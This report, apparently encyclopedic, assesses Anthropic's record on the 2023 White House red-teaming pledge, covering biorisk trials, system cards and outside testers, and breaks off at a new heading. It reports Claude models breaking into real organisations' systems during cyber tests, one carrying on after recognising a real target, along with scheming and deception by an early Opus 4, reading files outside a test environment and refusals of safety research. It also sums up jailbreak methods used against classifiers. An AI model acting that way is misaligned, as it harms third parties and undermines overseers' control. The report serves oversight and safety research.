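# Anthropic's record on the July 2023 White House red-teaming pledge

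## What did Anthropic promise in July 2023, and what would count as keeping it?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit.

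On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden convened Anthropic and six other companies (Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce eight voluntary commitments on AI. The first ("the pledge") is about red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or probing a model to find out what harm it can do or what harm people can make it do. For example, a red-teamer might ask a model for help with a dangerous virus, or look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Red-teaming is internal when the developer's own staff do it and external when outsiders do. The external part was new in 2023, since the seven companies had never before all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*.

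### The wording, turned into five checks

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full wording of the pledge. The pledge opens with a one-sentence commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. The companies concede that testing models for safety is still an open scientific problem. They promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that draws on independent domain experts and applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promise to give "significant attention" to five listed risk areas and to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

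For any given Claude model, that comes to five checks:

1. Anthropic's own staff red-teamed it.
2. Outsiders red-teamed it as well, and independent experts in the relevant fields were among them.
3. The work gave significant attention to all five risk areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; tool use, including control of physical systems; self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias and discrimination.
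4. Anthropic did the same for every other major public release in scope.
5. Anthropic published its procedures.

The first check is easy to apply, but the second is harder because the companies never defined "independent". The biosecurity specialists Anthropic hired for its 2023 biology project were outside domain experts, but a strict reader could object that a consultant paid by the developer is not independent. The pledge does not prohibit payment, and a red-teamer without a contract would rarely get access to an unreleased model. It therefore seems fair to count paid outsiders towards the second check and to give more weight to testers who choose their own questions and publish their own findings.

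The third check's concern about weapons is that AI systems could "lower barriers to entry". Researchers measure this as uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the internet and other existing tools. Asking a model dangerous questions and reading the answers isn't enough to measure uplift, because a correct answer that is also in a textbook adds little. A company could therefore run some biology tests and still fall short of "significant attention", though nobody has defined what that phrase requires.

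The fifth check relies on a different commitment, the sixth of the eight, under which companies publish a report with each significant new model in scope. The report should cover safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic's version is the system card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, so a card that explains how the biology tests worked but omits the most sensitive results would still pass.

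The pledge also includes a promise to continue research on interpretability (how models arrive at their outputs) and on resistance to misuse. That promise is left aside here because it is too open-ended to check and is not about testing particular models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the pledge differently, into three yes-or-no indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of the listed risks. It scores 16 signatories on one flagship model each. Assessing one model per company is a sensible way to compare 16 firms, but it cannot show whether a company tested every major release or only its best-known one, which the fourth check covers.

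### Does the testing have to come before release?

The pledge has no deadline for red-teaming, so a company that brought in red-teamers the day after releasing a model would not obviously have broken its commitment on "all major public releases".

The White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains a stricter version of the promise. In it, the companies commit to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before ...", with independent experts carrying out part of the testing. This version is also broader, because it covers the companies' "AI systems" without limiting the promise to the most powerful ones. But it is far less detailed, and mentions only biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects".

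The longer document is better evidence of what the companies agreed to, since it is the list of commitments and the fact sheet is the government's summary of it. But it also points towards testing before release. Its preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and lists external testing as part of that duty. The sixth commitment refers to adversarial testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense once the model is out. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) likewise described commitments to ensure that products are safe before companies release them. The fair standard is therefore testing that red-teamers finished, or at least began, before the release. Someone who insists on the letter of the pledge can reject that standard, but only by ignoring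 the text around the commitment.

### Which models count

The pledge binds a company only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This limit comes from a clause at the head of the list, which applies to all commitments about particular models. The clause gives the example of models more powerful than any "currently released", a group that included GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan.

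The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, the threshold stays at its July 2023 level, and nearly every serious model released since has exceeded it. If it refers to the day of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and the pledge covers only a model that outperforms everything else on the market.

In September 2023 eight more companies signed, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce. The White House's revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the clause's point of comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The likely reason is that most of the new signatories were not about to overtake GPT-4, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The September text also required attention to the listed risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualifier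 absent from the July version that Anthropic signed.

Four cases show how much turns on the reading.

| Model | July text, frontier at signing | July text, frontier at release | September text, company's own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | Out | Out | In |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | In | Probably in | In |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model (October 2025) | In | Out | Out |
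| A 2026 Claude flagship | In | In only if it beats every rival that day | In if it beats Anthropic's earlier models |

The July text does not cover Claude 2, because it came out ten days before the announcement and is one of the models that define the frontier. The text clearly covers Claude 3 Opus if the comparison is with the GPT-4 of 2023, which Opus beat on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published. Coverage is less clear if the comparison is with the models available in March 2024, because OpenAI had by then released a newer version of GPT-4 and Anthropic acknowledged that others had reported higher scores for that version.

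The readings differ most on the small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was never Anthropic's best but is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. Its predecessor, Claude 3 Haiku, was weaker than GPT-4, so the pledge doesn't cover it on any reading. The release-day reading gives an odd result for a 2026 flagship, because a very dangerous model would be exempt from the pledge if a competitor had released a slightly stronger one the week before.

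That oddity is a good reason to prefer the signing date. The list of named models is another, because it would be strange to name models if the bar were going to move within months. The argument against it is that "industry frontier" suggests a moving bar, and that a fixed one would cover cheap models nobody worries about. The word "major" in "major public releases" partly answers that objection. In practice, the fairest test of Anthropic is how it tested its flagship models from Claude 3 Opus onward, and thin testing of a small model is weaker evidence of a broken promise.

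The word "public" also affects when the pledge applies. In 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to launch partners for defensive security work, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A limited release like this is arguably not a "public release", however powerful the model is, so the pledge may not apply until a wider release follows.

### What the companies left open

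The pledge does not name a tester. In July 2023 there was no obvious government body to name, because Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) and its American counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) did not yet exist. Both later tested Claude models, but Anthropic could have met the second check by using private experts or a nonprofit such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) instead.

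The pledge also sets no minimum effort, so two consultants working for a weekend and fifty working for six months would both count as "external red-teaming". The companies did not promise outsiders any particular level of access, such as a version of the model without its safeguards, and they did not promise to delay a release if the red-teamers found something alarming. A company can therefore pass all five checks and still release a dangerous model.

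The commitments have no enforcement mechanism. AP pointed out on the day they were announced that they left unsettled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The privacy group EPIC made the same complaint in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The eight commitments are also loosely worded. When two researchers independently scored 480 pairs of company and indicator for the study, they agreed on 75.6% before discussion, and the team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

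All this makes the pledge easy to keep in a minimal way. It also means outsiders can judge Anthropic only on what Anthropic and its testers have chosen to publish. A test may still have taken place even if they published nothing about it.

### Has California's SB 53 replaced the pledge?

The companies said they "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, that did not undo the commitments. Anthropic's removal of them from its website in early 2025 did not undo them either, since regulation is the only end point the companies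 wrote down.

The leading American candidate for such a regulation is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and issue a transparency report before or when it releases each new frontier model. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

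California's SB 53 requires developers only to disclose their approach to external testing, not to carry it out. The framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess risks, and each transparency report must state the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds the words "if any" to its description of the second duty, since a developer that used no outside evaluators could report that and comply. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law is nearly as loose on internal testing. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) observes that it mandates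 no testing protocols and does not stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests.

SB 53 also covers a narrower range of risks than the pledge. It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It clearly covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons. It covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out much of what the pledge covers, such as helping a human hacker look for vulnerabilities. It covers self-replication only as a way of evading control, and it doesn't cover bias or discrimination.

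SB 53 does not cover substantially the same ground as a promise to do external red-teaming, because a company can comply with it without doing any. The opposite view has some support, since the clause refers to the same "issues" rather than the same duties, and SB 53 does give the fifth check legal force. The law can also make a voluntary practice binding, because a developer that commits to external testing in its framework can be punished for not following through. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic itself separates the two kinds of obligation. It has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own policy since September 2023 on testing for catastrophic risks and guarding against them, as voluntary and in places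 more demanding than the law.

The European Union's AI Act is arguably a better match on this point, because it requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. But the pledge's preamble refers to future American legislation, so a European law probably doesn't release Anthropic from the pledge.

American states have since moved closer to requiring outside scrutiny. California's governor signed laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Illinois does require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, under a bill that Edinger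 (2026) described in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* before it was signed. The law firm Morrison Foerster says those audits will start in 2028. However, checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures is different from red-teaming, which involves attacking the model.

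## What did Anthropic's own red-teaming do and find?

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an account of how it had red-teamed one of its models to see whether the model could help with biological weapons. The account is early evidence of the kind of testing the pledge describes, and Anthropic used several of the same methods in later work.

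### The 2023 biology project

Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts first agreed on which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. Making a weapon takes many correct steps, so a single alarming answer proves little. The experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning the model and learning how to jailbreak it. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public products, which let them see what the model could do unfiltered. The project also produced quantitative tests, and Anthropic aimed to automate such tests so that its staff could repeat them on later models.

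A hundred and fifty hours is about four weeks of full-time work for one person, which is a serious but not large effort.

Anthropic did not name the experts, and said only, in a statement later in 2023, that it had contracted with a third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. The experts almost certainly came from Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that Anthropic had approached the firm to red-team its models. He dated Gryphon's work with AI developers from February 2023, which is consistent with Anthropic's six-month period.

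Casagrande gave more detail about the method than Anthropic had. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked the models each question at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or made things up, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and answered a few critical ones accurately nearly every time.

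In its own summary, Anthropic similarly reported that its model sometimes gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert level, rarely in most areas but often in some. Larger models did better, and the company expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without mitigations could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and warned that the risks could become real in two to three years rather than five or more.

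The evidence that the risk was growing was better than the evidence for uplift. Gryphon tested versions of the models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that the same study a year earlier would probably have found the risk to be low. But nobody had yet properly compared people who had a model with people who had only a search engine, an experiment Anthropic said it still wanted to run. The research organisation RAND tried such a comparison with Gryphon's help, and teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack better but the scientific side no better. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. The 2023 claim about uplift therefore rested mostly on expert judgement.

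Anthropic also reported two mitigations. Changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, and classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) made it harder to extract a long chain of expert answers. The company said it had already put both into its public model. It withheld the questions, scores and detailed findings because it considered them highly sensitive, and briefed governments and other AI companies privately. Withholding them is reasonable for this subject, and the companies' commitments allow it, but outsiders cannot check how small the uplift was or how fast it was growing.

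The project is weaker evidence that Anthropic kept the pledge than it looks. Nearly all the work came before 21 July, so the pledge can't have prompted it. Anthropic also did not present it as the release test of any particular model, and the July text does not cover Claude 2, the company's newest public model at the time. Anthropic did not claim otherwise in its post. It called the work a "test project" for a repeatable method, and said it was building a team to apply that method to future models. However, a pilot counts towards the pledge only if the company goes on to use the method on models that the pledge covers.

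### From the pilot to Claude Opus 4

By March 2025, Anthropic had run the comparison missing in 2023, though only on a small scale. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of work across four model releases by the in-house group that studies dangerous capabilities. The group had Anthropic employees and outside participants from a company called Sepal AI answer questions about acquiring and planning to use a biological weapon. Those with a recent Claude model seemed to do better than those with only the internet.

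Even the highest-scoring plan from someone using a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The experts who red-teamed the model disagreed. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others found too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps but were getting closer to the point where its own policy would require stronger safeguards.

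The same account contains results on cyber capabilities, another of the pledge's risk areas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model, solved about a third of the challenges on a public hacking benchmark within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University helped test Claude on simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude could not carry out an attack on its own, but it succeeded with specialist tools the researchers had built.

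The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising a TIME investigation, reported that a worrying biology test result led Anthropic to delay the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days while the red team tried to work out whether the model was safe.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Perrigo (2025), writing in TIME, described the launch as the first real test of the RSP. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trial behind the decision. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 63% for people with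 Opus 4 and 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. The plans written with Claude also contained substantially fewer critical failures.

Anthropic concluded from this that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to build such weapons. It did not say that the model was dangerous. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". The question in the title is a good one, because turning a written plan into a working weapon takes much more work.

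The only laboratory evidence Anthropic had reported by then was thin. It came from a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. Another explanation is that the tasks were too easy. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to find out.

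The 2023 forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards two months before that window opened. The timing looks good on the narrow question of when models might start to give novices meaningful help, but the company that made the forecast also ran the tests and set the threshold. The forecast was about models without mitigations, so a lack of attacks would not refute it. Evidence from real use is ambiguous. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company shut down several scientists' work with its models because the work could have aided weapons development, but could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Those users were scientists, whereas the trials were mainly about novices.

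### How the RSP decides which tests to run

The RSP made this kind of testing routine. Anthropic identifies a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, sets a threshold for it, and chooses tests that should show whether a new model has reached that threshold. Version 3.0 (February 2026) kept this approach and added periodic Risk Reports on the dangers from Anthropic's models as a whole. Anthropic updates those assessments in system cards as it releases new models.

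Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 broadly concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help with new weapons for more expert teams. Anthropic still uses both expert probing and repeatable tests, as it did in 2023. The contents of its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview list expert red-teaming, uplift trials on virology protocols and a catastrophic biology scenario, and automated tests for each threshold.

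Under the RSP, Anthropic can rely on an earlier assessment when a new model is weaker than the one it assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its RSP summary by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had released in June. Anthropic still tested Opus 5 before deployment, so this isn't a gap in itself, but the pledge covers red-teaming of every major release in scope, whether or not the model is more capable than earlier ones. Because the RSP is about catastrophes, it gives Anthropic no reason to test for bias or discrimination, which the pledge lists alongside weapons.

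### Two system cards against the five risk areas

The first flagship model covered by the pledge was Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Its model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, reports test results for biology, cyber capabilities, autonomous replication and bias. Anthropic found that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic released its newest flagship model on 9 November 2026 under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the underlying model is the same. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. The right-hand column below follows Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

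| Risk area in the pledge | Claude 3 (March 2024) | Mythos and Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Biology only | Detailed biology results; no section on radiological weapons |
| Cyber capabilities | Covered | Covered in a chapter of its own |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Tool use within the replication tests; nothing on physical systems | Extensive on tool use; no section on physical systems |
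| Self-replication | Covered | Autonomy and escapes from test environments; no section on replication itself |
| Societal harms such as bias | Covered | Influence campaigns; no section on bias |

Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each card, so the gaps in the right-hand column may be gaps in his review. Part of the US Department of Energy evaluates Claude's nuclear and radiological knowledge in a classified setting, which partly explains the radiological gap. The gap on physical systems is harder to explain. Anthropic ran an experiment in 2025 on how much Claude helped its staff operate a robot dog, and the 5.2 launch post mentions progress on robotics evaluations, but as one of the model's achievements.

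The newer card goes much further on biology than anything Anthropic published in 2023. Teams that included experts had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Both appear to be harmless stand-ins for weapons research. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's contributions.

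Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed its decision. He also disagreed with its decision on one of the autonomy thresholds. His complaint about biology matters more here because, although the RSP determines which tests Anthropic runs, the tests constrain Anthropic less than they seem to if nobody outside the company knows what counts as a failing result.

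A system card also doesn't always show who did the red-teaming. For Fable 5, however, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company had put the model through both internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing.

### The July 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

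All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the internet accessible. While looking for a hidden piece of information, as the exercise required, the models went after real targets. One of them, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real but carried on. The most recent, an internal research model, eventually stopped.

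Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. By the end of August it had resumed internal and external testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had isolated its riskier test environments more strongly and added monitoring that can stop a run in progress. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow common rules, including checking that an environment is sealed and telling the model exactly what is off limits.

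In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and corrected its explanation of the first three. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, blaming the set-up more than the models' behaviour. After further study it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the system card for the 5.1 models that month, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

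The incidents are evidence both for and against Anthropic having kept the pledge. They leave little doubt that it was testing cyber capabilities on a large scale, with an outside partner and without the usual safeguards. But the earliest incident dates from January, and Anthropic noticed none of them until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. It had generally run automated reviews only after the tests, on a sample of the transcripts. Giving "significant attention" to a risk surely includes checking what the models did during the tests. The company has since added checks for this behaviour, and the 5.2 card includes one for publishing harmful material to public software libraries, which a model had done in one of the incidents.

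Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) noted on 1 September that OpenAI had already published a METR review of its own incident.

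## Which outside organisations tested Claude models before release?

UK AISI, its American counterpart, METR, Apollo Research and several private companies have tested unreleased Claude models since 2024. Some worked with Anthropic for months and saw how its safeguards were built, while others had two weeks with the model and a questionnaire.

### The government tests

There is no public record that an independent organisation tested Claude 3 Opus, the first flagship model the pledge covers, before its release in March 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute was then about four months old.

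The first recorded test was in June 2024, when Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before release. UK AISI shared its results with its US counterpart. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a voluntary agreement to give the US institute access to major new models before and after public release.

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October. The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. In one American test, the model had to improve other machine-learning models, scored from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best that humans had managed). Sonnet averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks it succeeded 66% of the time, against 64%. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests.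 The institutes published their results in November, about four weeks after the release.

In 2025 both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That year Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem in the final model. Outside testers rarely give such blunt advice in public, though this advice concerned a version that Anthropic never released.

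UK AISI has since focused partly on sabotage. It tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 as research assistants in simulated AI companies, where they had chances to weaken safety work, for example by slipping bugs into oversight tools. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. In 2026 AISI ran an expanded set of these tests on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

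Mythos Preview had outside testing on the widest range of subjects. Anthropic gave it to external groups, including government organisations, to examine cyber capabilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic did not name the government organisations in its summary. UK AISI was one of them, and judged the model a step up from earlier frontier models, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*.

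| Model and release | Outside testers | Timing | What they tested | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | None documented | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI | Before | Safety, in general terms | The fact of the test |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | UK and US institutes | Before | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Joint report |
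| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | UK and US institutes | Before | Risks covered by the RSP | Short mention in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, May and August 2025 | UK and US institutes; Apollo Research (Opus 4) | Before and after | Safeguards; scheming | Anthropic's account; Apollo's findings |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Before | Sabotage of safety research | Technical report |
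| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI and other groups | Before | Four risk areas; sabotage | UK AISI's findings; system card |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | UK AISI | Before | Sabotage of safety research | UK AISI's findings |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | METR | Before | Hard software and research tasks | METR's summary |
| Mythos 5 | UK AISI | July, after release | Cyber capabilities | Incident reports |
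| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | METR; Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Before | AI research ability; cyber safeguards | METR's summary; system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Not named in the system card's summary | Before | AI research ability | One sentence in that summary |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, November 2026 | METR; UK AISI | Before | AI research ability; alignment and ease of monitoring | METR's summary; UK AISI's report |

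The table covers only the main releases. The record is weakest in the last column because, for several models, the public knows that a government tested them but not what it found.

### What deeper access made possible

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the best evidence on outside testers' access. US CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, both before and after deployment.

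Anthropic gave testers models with no safeguards, models with all of them, and versions in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger defences. The unprotected version could also help them score attacks by estimating how harmful an answer would be if an attack succeeded. Anthropic also shared documents on how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on what the classifiers should block. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only a refusal, but these testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when an attack was getting closer.

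The institutes found several weaknesses:

- A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the early classifiers entirely. Anthropic patched this.
- A universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many different harmful requests, hid the exchange from the usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example.
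- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests, and Anthropic improved its detection in response.
- Other universal jailbreaks broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the account in September 2025.

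This account comes from Anthropic, and it doesn't separate what the testers found before each release from what they found afterwards. Still, testers with only a finished product probably couldn't have found as much in the same time, and the restructured safeguards are an example of outside red-teaming changing a product.

### METR and the private testers

METR's work on Claude in 2026 has mostly concerned a different danger, that a model could take over AI research and development, which might speed up progress faster than anyone could make it safe. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need to write harder tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still thought the model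 was unlikely to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of mistakes it saw the model make and partly because of information from Anthropic.

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied even more on Anthropic, drawing mainly on the company's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. The model was very good at a competition to train a small language model quickly, but below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

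METR was not paid for this work, which removes one common objection to outside testers. But Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also noted that it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The testing can fairly be called independent, although Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and influenced the wording.

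Anthropic hired three other firms to attack the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. In the system card, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did produce a working attack by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker that extracted useful information for two of 200 harmful or borderline queries. Trajectory Labs spent about half as many hours as Anthropic's biology experts did in 2023, but it was testing the safeguards of a model that was about to go on sale.

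A partner made the most useful outside finding on the 5.1 models by accident, when it noticed a near-final version of Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment. The partner then found that Fable 5, which was already public, had used the same method. Anthropic rated the episode as low severity, but acknowledged that cases like this were "caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations", which is a strong argument for external red-teaming. Partners made two other observations that Anthropic considered less worrying but could not describe without a third party's permission.

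METR also has the clearest record of outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, a forerunner of today's Risk Reports. Version 3.0 of the RSP requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to how these reports are governed and reviewed. In November METR published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR (2026) recommends that assessment over its own pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 because the assessment drew on far more internal information. The pre-release test had found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

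### Why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1

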